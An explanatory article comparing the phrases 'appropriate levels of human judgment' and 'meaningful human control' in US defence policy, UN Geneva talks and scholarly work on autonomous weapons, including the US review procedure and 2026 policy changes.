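# Appropriate human judgment and meaningful human control in international texts on military AI

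## What the two phrases are about

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control" are competing terms for the role people should keep in attacks by weapons that can find and strike targets by themselves. The US Department of Defense has used the first phrase since its 2012 policy directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The advocacy group Article 36 proposed the second in 2013, and campaigners and many governments have since adopted it. Diplomats have argued over which phrase to use for more than a decade, mostly at United Nations talks in Geneva.

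A crew might launch a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, towards a district where they believe the enemy runs air-defence radars. The munition circles for perhaps an hour until its receiver picks up a signal that matches one in its memory, then dives onto the source. At launch the crew knows what sort of object it will strike, but not which one, or exactly where or when. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), pointed to radar-hunting munitions in a November 2026 AFP interview, which Head Topics republished as *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. Gisel worried that the radar might stand on infrastructure that civilians also use.

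Somebody on the launching side must know at least which signals will set the weapon off, what else in the district emits them, how long the search will last, and who lives or works near the likely sources. Somebody must also decide that destroying a radar there is worth the harm it may do. The district keeps changing while the munition circles, so it matters whether anyone can still call it off. Gisel gave the example of a fighter who surrenders or is wounded between activation and strike, and whom the law then protects. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the Geneva talks, gave the example of a ceasefire that the two sides agree after a commander has authorised the attack. A strike on the authorised target would then be "unintended".

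### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

The munition in this example is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated, it can identify, select and engage (attack) a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This definition follows the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which has met in Geneva since 2017. The munition meets the definition even though the crew chose the radar signal, because a weapon still counts as autonomous when an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

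It is harder to distinguish an autonomous weapon from an ordinary guided one. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current edition of the directive, treats a weapon as only semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So the munition would have been semi-autonomous if the crew had located one radar and sent it against that radar, but sending it after any radar of a certain type makes it autonomous. The chair of the Geneva expert group stated a very similar distinction in September 2026, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript.

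A weapon's autonomy does not depend on its appearance or on whether it uses artificial intelligence. Anews, in an explainer on the Geneva talks, notes that a person may make every targeting decision for a remotely operated drone, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI. Gisel counts anti-personnel mines and the missile defences of warships among the autonomous weapons that have existed for decades. The US directive does not cover mines.

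A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) distinguish this use of autonomy, which informs a commander's choice of target, from two others: hitting a target the commander has already chosen, and selecting targets the commander did not know of when the weapon was activated. Suppose that software sifts a week of intercepted signals and lists twelve probable radar sites, and an officer approves ten of them for missile strikes. These strikes do not involve an autonomous weapon as defined, because a person approved each target before the attack. This is true even if the officer spent only four seconds on each site.

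Soldiers and diplomats often describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon strikes only what a person has selected or approved. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and strikes by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and strikes by itself and nobody can intervene. The US directive does not use these terms, but the "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised autonomous" and "autonomous" weapons in its glossary are close to them. Warship missile defence is the usual example of a human on the loop. As Gisel described it, soldiers oversee the system but do not approve each shot. The radar-hunting munition could fit any of the three descriptions. If an operator picks the radar, the human is in the loop. If the munition picks it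 and a data link lets the operator abort, the human is on the loop. If the link fails or never existed, the human is out of the loop.

Some researchers want finer gradations. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, set out levels of control adapted from research on human-machine interaction. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reworked them slightly into five types, ordered from most human control to most machine control. The United States has argued against defining autonomous weapons by levels of autonomy, because it considers how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do to be what matters in law. This objection has some merit. The loop terms, at least, describe only a person's position at the moment of attack, and leave out whether that person understood the weapon and what anyone did before launch.

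### The rules that the person has to apply

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon. Its duties fall on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. Three of its rules come up in almost every dispute over autonomous weapons.

*Distinction* requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying only civilians. A weapon set to attack the bus while it carries soldiers may reach it after it has become a protected object again.

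*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It would not prevent an attack on a radar on an empty hill, where no civilian harm is expected. If the same radar were on the roof of a pumping station that supplies a town, destroying it might be proportionate if it guides missiles that are keeping relief flights out, but might not be if the enemy has a dozen other radars.

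*Precautions* means taking feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a time when the streets are empty, or calling off an attack when the facts change. Giving the munition a smaller search area or a shorter flight would also be a precaution.

The United States holds that the commander makes the legal judgments and that a fairly simple machine can carry them out, and nobody in these debates supposes that the software must do the legal reasoning itself. If a whole area is a lawful target, such as an enemy headquarters complex, then a weapon confined to that area resembles artillery. If a radio signal comes only from military equipment, a sensor tuned to it can do much of what the law requires in distinguishing military from civilian objects. The ICRC accepts part of this reasoning and uses it to support a limit. It wants states to confine autonomous weapons to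 objects that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their status is much less likely to change between launch and strike than that of a bus. Proportionality is harder to address this way, because a radar's signal carries no information about who is standing next to the radar.

### Judgment and control

Judgment is the mental act of weighing the facts against the law and the aims of the mission, and deciding whether to use force. The term leaves open when this happens. An officer who studies the district all morning, narrows the search area and orders the launch at noon has exercised judgment over the attack, even if nobody intervenes after that.

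Control is power over where the weapon goes, what it may strike and whether it stops. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and control through human-machine interaction while the weapon operates. A crew can therefore exercise some control without steering the weapon directly, by setting a boundary or a time limit before launch. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether that is enough.

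A person can exercise judgment over the use of force without having control over the weapon, or have control without exercising judgment. The US paper gives the hypothetical example of an operator who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button, reflexively, to approve the strikes it recommends. That operator exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". An artillery gunner, by contrast, may choose a target with great care but cannot control the shell after firing it. The US paper also describes a safety system on Air Force jets that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. During those seconds the pilot has less control but is much more likely to stay alive, as the pilot intends. On this view, control is useful only as a means to lawful and intended results.

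Campaigners respond that judgment alone is not enough. Human Rights Watch (2020) called "control" a stronger and broader term than "judgment". Human Rights Watch (2025) later argued that people should exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it, because they must weigh civilian harm against military advantage in surroundings that change quickly. It added that a kill switch is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it.

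The button-presser example shows that control is not sufficient, but judgment is not sufficient either. If the radar crew surrenders while the munition circles overhead, the strike can hit people whom the law now protects, even though nobody misjudged anything at launch. How much this matters depends on how much can change between launch and strike. Gisel considered the risks relatively limited for a ship defending itself on the high seas against missiles with recognisable signatures. The risks are far greater for a munition that flies over a town for an hour. The US directive partly addresses this by calling for weapons that finish their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that otherwise break off or seek further input from an operator.

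The Geneva drafts have tended to put "judgment" and "control" in one phrase. According to Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, US diplomats objected to combining them "in a single package". They argued that a joint standard leaves more room for different interpretations.

### What kind of text, and who can block it

The force of the same words depends on the kind of document they appear in. A *national directive* is an internal order. The American one binds the Pentagon's offices and commands, but other governments had no vote on it and a later administration can rewrite it. A *political declaration* is a text that states endorse publicly without binding themselves in law. Examples include the US-led Political Declaration of 2023, and the documents of the REAIM summits (on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held since 2023) have the same standing.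 Such language has recently appeared in contracts too, which bind the parties that sign them. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* notes that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing policy requirements for human control.

A *General Assembly resolution* passes by majority vote among all UN members and does not bind them, so *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), resolution 80/57, "calls upon" states to work towards completing the Geneva elements. The General Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

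The Geneva talks take place under the *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol would bind the states that accept it. But the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Not every text produced under the CCW is binding. The expert group's September 2026 report sets out elements of an instrument without settling its legal nature, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the stated understanding that those elements create no new obligations. In November the review conference gave the group two more years and left the legal form open.

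According to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*, a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations in October 2026 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, and the United States and Russia were among the five. Under Geneva's procedure, either country could have blocked the same call alone. A majority in New York can therefore choose stronger but non-binding wording, while any wording in Geneva that might one day become law must be acceptable to both countries.

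### The texts and their wording

- 21 November 2012, US Directive 3000.09: "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
- 2013, Article 36's proposal: "meaningful human control"
- 25 January 2023, US Directive 3000.09, reissued: "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
- February 2023, REAIM Call to Action: "human oversight"
- November 2023, US-led Political Declaration: "appropriate care"; "context-informed judgments"
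- September 2024, REAIM Blueprint for Action: "human judgment and control over the use of force"
- 1 December 2025, General Assembly resolution 80/57: "the role of humans in the use of force"
- 18 December 2025, Geneva rolling text: "context-appropriate human judgement and control"
- Early 2026, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon: "human control"
- July 2026, draft report of the Geneva expert group: "human judgement and control"
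- 4 September 2026, adopted report of the Geneva expert group: "control and human judgment"

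## The US directive on appropriate levels of human judgment

The oldest of these texts, Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's rule for building and using weapons with autonomous functions. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 original, called the January 2023 edition the first major update. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). However, the text grew from 15 pages to 24. *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (Breaking Defense, 2023) highlighted the addition of paragraphs of ethical principles for AI and a full-page flow chart of the decisions officials must make.

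The 2023 edition kept the central rule that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must make it possible for commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 edition drops the word "human", but this change is smaller than it looks because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

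### The rule, word by word

The directive's rule on human judgment applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon complies if it *allows* people to exercise judgment. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. A well-designed weapon therefore still complies with the design rule even if its crew breaks the rule on care by launching it without thinking. The military services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise the judgment that the design allows.

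In the directive, "commanders and operators" exercise the judgment. They may be different people acting at different times, and the directive does not require any one of them to know everything relevant to a strike.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains "human judgment" as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon. Somebody must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The Research Service adds that the directive does not require a human in the loop. Judgment before launch can be enough, as long as the weapon stays within the intended bounds. The directive's 2012 edition mentioned only a time limit, and the 2023 edition added geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints".

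People must exercise this judgment "over the use of force", which is broader than judgment over each target. In its 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States described the rule as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" whose programming makes targeting "decisions".

Even if nobody knew of the particular targets at activation, the commander must still estimate the civilian harm. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) list what the estimate should take into account:

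- the civilians and civilian objects likely to be in the area while the weapon is working
- how well the weapon selects military objectives
- the danger to civilians when it strikes one
- how many military objectives it is likely to meet there
- how well any precautions work

The precautions might be warnings to civilian air traffic, monitoring of the weapon, or a self-destruct mechanism. This list is much more concrete than anything in the directive about what a commander should judge, but it is a proposal to other governments and does not bind American officers.

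The directive does not define "appropriate levels" or set a minimum level. The United States calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level may vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the circumstances, and even between functions of a single weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better, and the American examples are Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which shoot down incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. In practice, people within the Department of Defense decide what is appropriate. The services that develop a weapon decide first, senior officials check some of their decisions, and commanders in the field decide again.

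The directive does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets with nobody watching. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that a number of news reports have wrongly said it does. Horowitz likewise said in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

### The senior review

The directive controls the more novel weapons mainly through a procedure. Some things fall outside it altogether: cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, and systems that are not weapons. Four kinds of weapon fall under the directive but do not need the senior review:

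- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

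The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that select objects ("materiel") as targets. "Operator-supervised" means that operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser because it does not require the incoming attack to be fast or massed.

An exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon. Acquisition rules must therefore require officials to document why they consider a weapon exempt, before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not move an exempt weapon into another autonomous role without specific approval.

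All other autonomous weapons need the review, including ordinary weapons converted into autonomous ones. A weapon that has already passed needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, change substantially from what the reviewers approved. A new version of the radar-hunting munition would need the review, because it searches for targets rather than defending anything, unless an earlier approval covered it.

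A service sends its request to the under secretary of defense for policy. A working group supports the reviewers. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff, and all are government employees or serving military personnel. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, which is roughly when a programme moves from early design to building the system. Three officials must approve it again before it enters operational use.

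| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design includes the capabilities people need to exercise it | The system, its interface, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed people to exercise it |
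| Limits and bystanders | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or gets operator input; the design and plan of use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures; engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
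| Operators | No separate item | Operators and commanders have and use adequate training; trained operators can readily understand the interface |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The reviewers mostly examine plans in the first review and results in the second. The directive gives them no failure rate to apply and leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and notes that the lowest possible risk would come from never engaging a target.

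In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit on waivers. A waiver lifts only the senior review, so the design rule, the testing requirements and the ordinary legal review of new weapons still apply.

### The American case against "control"

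US diplomats set out their objections to "human control" most fully in the 2018 working paper. They preferred to ask whether a weapon carries out the intentions of the people using it. They saw the danger as the "unintended engagement", which covers both force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to hit and civilian damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow.

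The United States argues that using autonomous functions to guide munitions has *increased* states' control over the use of force, largely because the munitions are more likely to hit what their users want to hit. Hellfire and Javelin missiles use such functions to home in on a target that an operator has identified. The HARM missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell sense categories of target and guide themselves to what they find. Automation can also take over basic tasks and leave an operator more time to understand the situation. In a later working paper, the United States (2019) added that autonomy in weapons could reduce civilian casualties.

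The remaining US arguments are about regulation. The United States argued that people understand "control" in different ways, and that the controls of one weapon are a poor guide to those of another. It said that existing weapons treaties are meant to ensure distinction, proportionality and precautions, not to increase human control for its own sake. It also warned that technology would soon overtake any new international standard for human-machine interaction.

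Missile-defence systems are a strong argument against requiring manual control. A gunner aiming by hand at a missile a few seconds away will probably miss, so such a rule would lead to deaths. But the crew can still control the system by deciding when to switch it on and off. The directive exempts defensive weapons of this kind from senior review only if operators can intervene, so the Pentagon evidently regards that sort of control as a safeguard, even though US diplomats object to the word "control".

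The guided missiles are less persuasive as a group. A Hellfire that homes in on a vehicle makes the operator more likely to hit that vehicle. A HARM may select among radars that its crew has never located, so the crew's intention is vaguer. The vaguer an intention is, the more easily a weapon fulfils it. If a crew means to destroy any radar of a certain type in a district, then a strike on one of them is intended, even if the crew would have called it off after seeing the site. The directive covers the worst cases by defining engagements that cause excessive civilian damage as unintended. It also requires the reviewers to consider risks to non-targets, but they do so long before anyone chooses the district.

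Patriot is an awkward example for the American side because the working paper cites it both for autonomous functions that outperform a human gunner and for shooting down friendly aircraft. The United States concludes that operator error often causes such accidents and that better training and adherence to procedure could prevent them. That may well be right, and it supports the American view that putting a person at the controls is not enough. But it also means that operators may not exercise good judgment even when a weapon allows them to.

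The argument from existing treaties is mostly sound, with at least one old exception. The 1907 Hague convention on sea mines banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. That rule covers only one type of weapon, so it is consistent with the American claim that no broadly applicable standard of control exists, but it suggests that states can write a rule about control without specifying any technology. The directive's requirement that engagements end within the intended time has been in place since 2012, so the worry that standards will become obsolete seems overstated.

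Critics also fear that nobody will be accountable for what an autonomous weapon does. The United States replies that machines are not "intervening moral agents", and that commanders and operators answer for their decisions whatever weapon they use. The 2020 commentaries extend this to designers and to the officials who authorise a purchase. But they also hold that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction does not by itself violate the law of war, and that decisions must be judged by the information available at the time. So if someone reasonably decided to launch a munition and a sensor fault caused it to destroy a clinic, no individual would have broken the law. The same is true of an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place. The worry with autonomous weapons is that more of the outcome may depend on the machine, and less on a decision that somebody can answer for.

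### A standard that each state applies to itself

If "appropriate" has no definition, the government using the weapon decides whether it has met the standard. Any other government that adopted the phrase could do the same, with looser reviews or none. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that outsiders cannot tell whether the US review procedure is being used. It cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The public record does not show whether the Pentagon had built nothing that needed review, had kept its reviews secret, or had categorized weapons to avoid review.

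KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed ten officials, working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, about six tenets of responsible AI from a 2021 department memo. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

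The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The audit covered the tenets, which are weaker than a directive, and did not cover the senior review. Its findings are still a reason not to rely on a department's internal checks alone, particularly when the department is in a hurry.

The United States replies that the law of war binds governments whatever level of judgment they choose. The United States considers that law a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons. A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of it. No single level of judgment suits both a ship's missile defences and a bomber, so the United States would rather governments compare how they review weapons than negotiate a common level.

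This reply has some merit, because states are also the first to apply the rules on proportionality and would be the first to apply a rule on "meaningful human control" unless a treaty set up inspectors. But the reply relies heavily on national reviews, and the American legal review is partly voluntary. The United States has not joined the 1977 protocol that obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons, and it does not regard that duty as customary law, although it carries out such reviews as a matter of policy. States would still judge themselves under a more detailed standard, but other governments, courts and legislators would have more specific requirements to hold them to.

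Some American legislators also want more detail. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law in a draft defence bill it finished on 10 June 2026. Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation. Fail-safe mechanisms would have to enable manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also codify the review process and create a repository of failures and near misses. These senators accept the American phrase and explain it largely by listing means of control, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that "control" obscures the real issues.

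### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved but did not publish a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. A June Bloomberg report, republished by NDTV, quotes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes a future move from current human-in-the-loop systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

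The same doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it does not supply. It also makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use. The word "actions" in the quoted passage could cover redirecting a surveillance drone as well as opening fire, so the passage does not necessarily describe a plan for AI to start attacks. Even if it does, the directive already permits AI to start them, subject to the senior review unless an exemption applies.

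The doctrine is harder to reconcile with what the Pentagon tells the public. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may fairly describe current practice, at least if missile defences such as Phalanx are left out. But the directive does not require this practice, and according to the doctrine, it is expected to change.

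On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of the directive. The update must take account of fast-changing AI and ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy of speeding up the use of AI and removing unnecessary barriers to it.

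The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". The closest phrase, "appropriate human oversight", appears only in a complaint that competitors show little regard for it. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person watching an AI system that initiates actions could meet that definition. A person who corrects the software after a bad strike might also meet it, because the definition does not require anyone to be able to stop a particular attack.

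The memorandum is also meant to prevent any company from disabling or restricting an AI system on which US forces depend, a concern that followed the Pentagon's contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to an introduction to commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, accountability for the use of AI lies with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. The memorandum continues the directive's approach on that point.

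Outside experts have focused on the directive's definitions. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need an update instead. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, while the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once increasingly shapes the decision to strike. It proposes that the definition include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it runs on a server far from the weapon.

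The present definition may already cover such software, since it depends on what a system does once activated. However, the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and a military service could argue that its command software is not a weapon. The revision could settle this question. But if a person still approves each target, the software remains decision support under either definition, and the senior review would not apply.

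The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Indian news agency IANS reported that the Pentagon had not released the revised directive by late September, and there was still no public sign of it in early December. The latest public version is therefore the 2023 edition, which contains the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, used similar language when announcing a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, promising that it would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

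Meanwhile, the department is reorganising around autonomous weapons. It plans to have a new four-star command for uncrewed systems in initial operation by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the annual reviews go ahead as ordered, the department will have considered revising the directive's wording at least once more by then.

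## The campaign for meaningful human control

The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", came out of a dispute about British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". His ministry had been less firm in a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It wrote that there was "only a small technical step" between a drone that reports targets to a supervisor and one that fires based on its own sensors, and that the latter would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 pointed out the mismatch and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

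Article 36 takes its name from the article on weapon reviews in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

Article 36 thought a promise of "human control" was too weak, because people set some limits on the mission of even the most independent weapon. It listed three requirements for control to be meaningful. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object came up as a target, the aim of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects in that place. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what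 happens. Article 36 wanted people to exercise control in every attack, whereas the US directive of the year before had required designers to make human judgment possible.

### Control over individual attacks

Article 36 chose the word "attacks" because many duties in the law of war apply to attacks. The 1977 protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose suitable means, and cancel the attack in certain circumstances. Article 36 (2016) built a legal argument on these duties. An attack must aim at a specific military objective, and an object counts as one only if destroying it offers a military advantage at the time. Because the rules address people, a person must judge each attack in the circumstances of the moment and have some means of acting on that judgment. Article 36 concluded that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next without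 a new human decision. Article 36 (2014) held that existing law already assumed that people control when, where and how they use weapons, and that states should make this an explicit legal requirement.

A single attack can still include several strikes. If a weapon hits the vehicles of one armoured group, in a bounded area known to the commander, one legal judgment may reasonably cover them all. If the vehicles are spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about what surrounds each one, and at some point a single judgment is no longer enough. Article 36 concedes that the law does not define that point. It fears that autonomy will extend the limit until commanders approve whole operations based on their expected total effects, including strikes that would be unlawful if judged separately. The national weapon reviews that the United States favours might not catch this, because the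 reviewers would be using the same expanded concept of an attack.

This argument does not depend on predictions about how well machines will perform, so better sensors would not refute it. But it places little restriction on a single radar-hunting munition, because the munition destroys itself on the first radar it finds and cannot attack again. It restricts a swarm of twenty such munitions, or a drone that can reload, much more. How the single munition should be treated depends almost entirely on what "meaningful" means.

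### Talking about people before defining machines

The phrase "meaningful human control" was useful to diplomats partly because they could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. The US definition covers weapons in many arsenals, including missile defences that have been in service for decades. Britain's defence ministry used "autonomous" only for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent. No existing weapon can do that, so a treaty based on the British definition would not have covered any weapons in use.

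Governments could discuss what people must do without first agreeing on which weapons are autonomous. A delegate could say, for example, that somebody must know what is in the target area without saying whether the Phalanx gun is autonomous. In 2016 Article 36 proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as those that operate with some autonomy and "without the necessary forms of human control", which would have turned the argument about definitions into an argument about control. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) noted as other advantages that governments and publics could follow the discussion whatever their technical knowledge, and that nobody had to predict how a fast-moving technology would develop.

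The idea of meaningful human control caught on quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* described it as the main common ground at the first Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, counted nine states that raised human control in their statements in 2014 and at least 27 in 2015. Some of these states preferred "appropriate" or "effective" to "meaningful".

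The agreement partly postponed the question of what control is necessary. As the phrase spread, people dropped the words "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR warned as early as 2014 that some speakers meant control over weapon systems, others control over their critical functions, and others control over each attack. Heather Roff, a researcher, had worked on the idea with Article 36's head, Richard Moyes. In CERL's *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay she wrote after a 2024 conference in Vienna, she recalled that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table. Article 36 said in 2016 that it had always offered the phrase as a way to structure the debate and not as its conclusion. But a ban on weapons that lack the necessary control is circular until someone defines that control.

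### Four accounts of what makes control meaningful

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from how militaries already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet few people would say that the pilot has lost control. At least 30 countries had human-supervised defences against missiles or rockets. From such cases they drew three conditions for meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully; and the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, to allow effective control. No single person needs all the information, because people in a chain of command may rely on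 each other's decisions.

A more demanding account came from Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper she wrote with Moyes. They asked what puts a person in control of any technology, and named four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
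- timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

The paper describes three layers of meaningful human control. Before a war, people design weapons and train the users. During it they control attacks, and afterwards they hold somebody responsible for failures. Work in one layer does not excuse neglect in another. A general's strategic order cannot replace control at the tactical level, where somebody must judge each attack. The paper is less strict about intervention than campaigners usually are. "Timely" intervention might mean picoseconds or days, depending on the technology, and another system could intervene instead of a person.

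Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapted a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their everyday actions. Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. For example, the system would have to register whether children were at the target and behave differently if their presence changed the reasons for attacking. Tracking depends on how the system would respond if circumstances were different, so good results alone do not prove it. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

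Their "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it is able to do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. If the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, then nobody meets the condition, even if everyone means well. The two philosophers also accept an odd consequence of their theory, which is that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is culpable because of that control.

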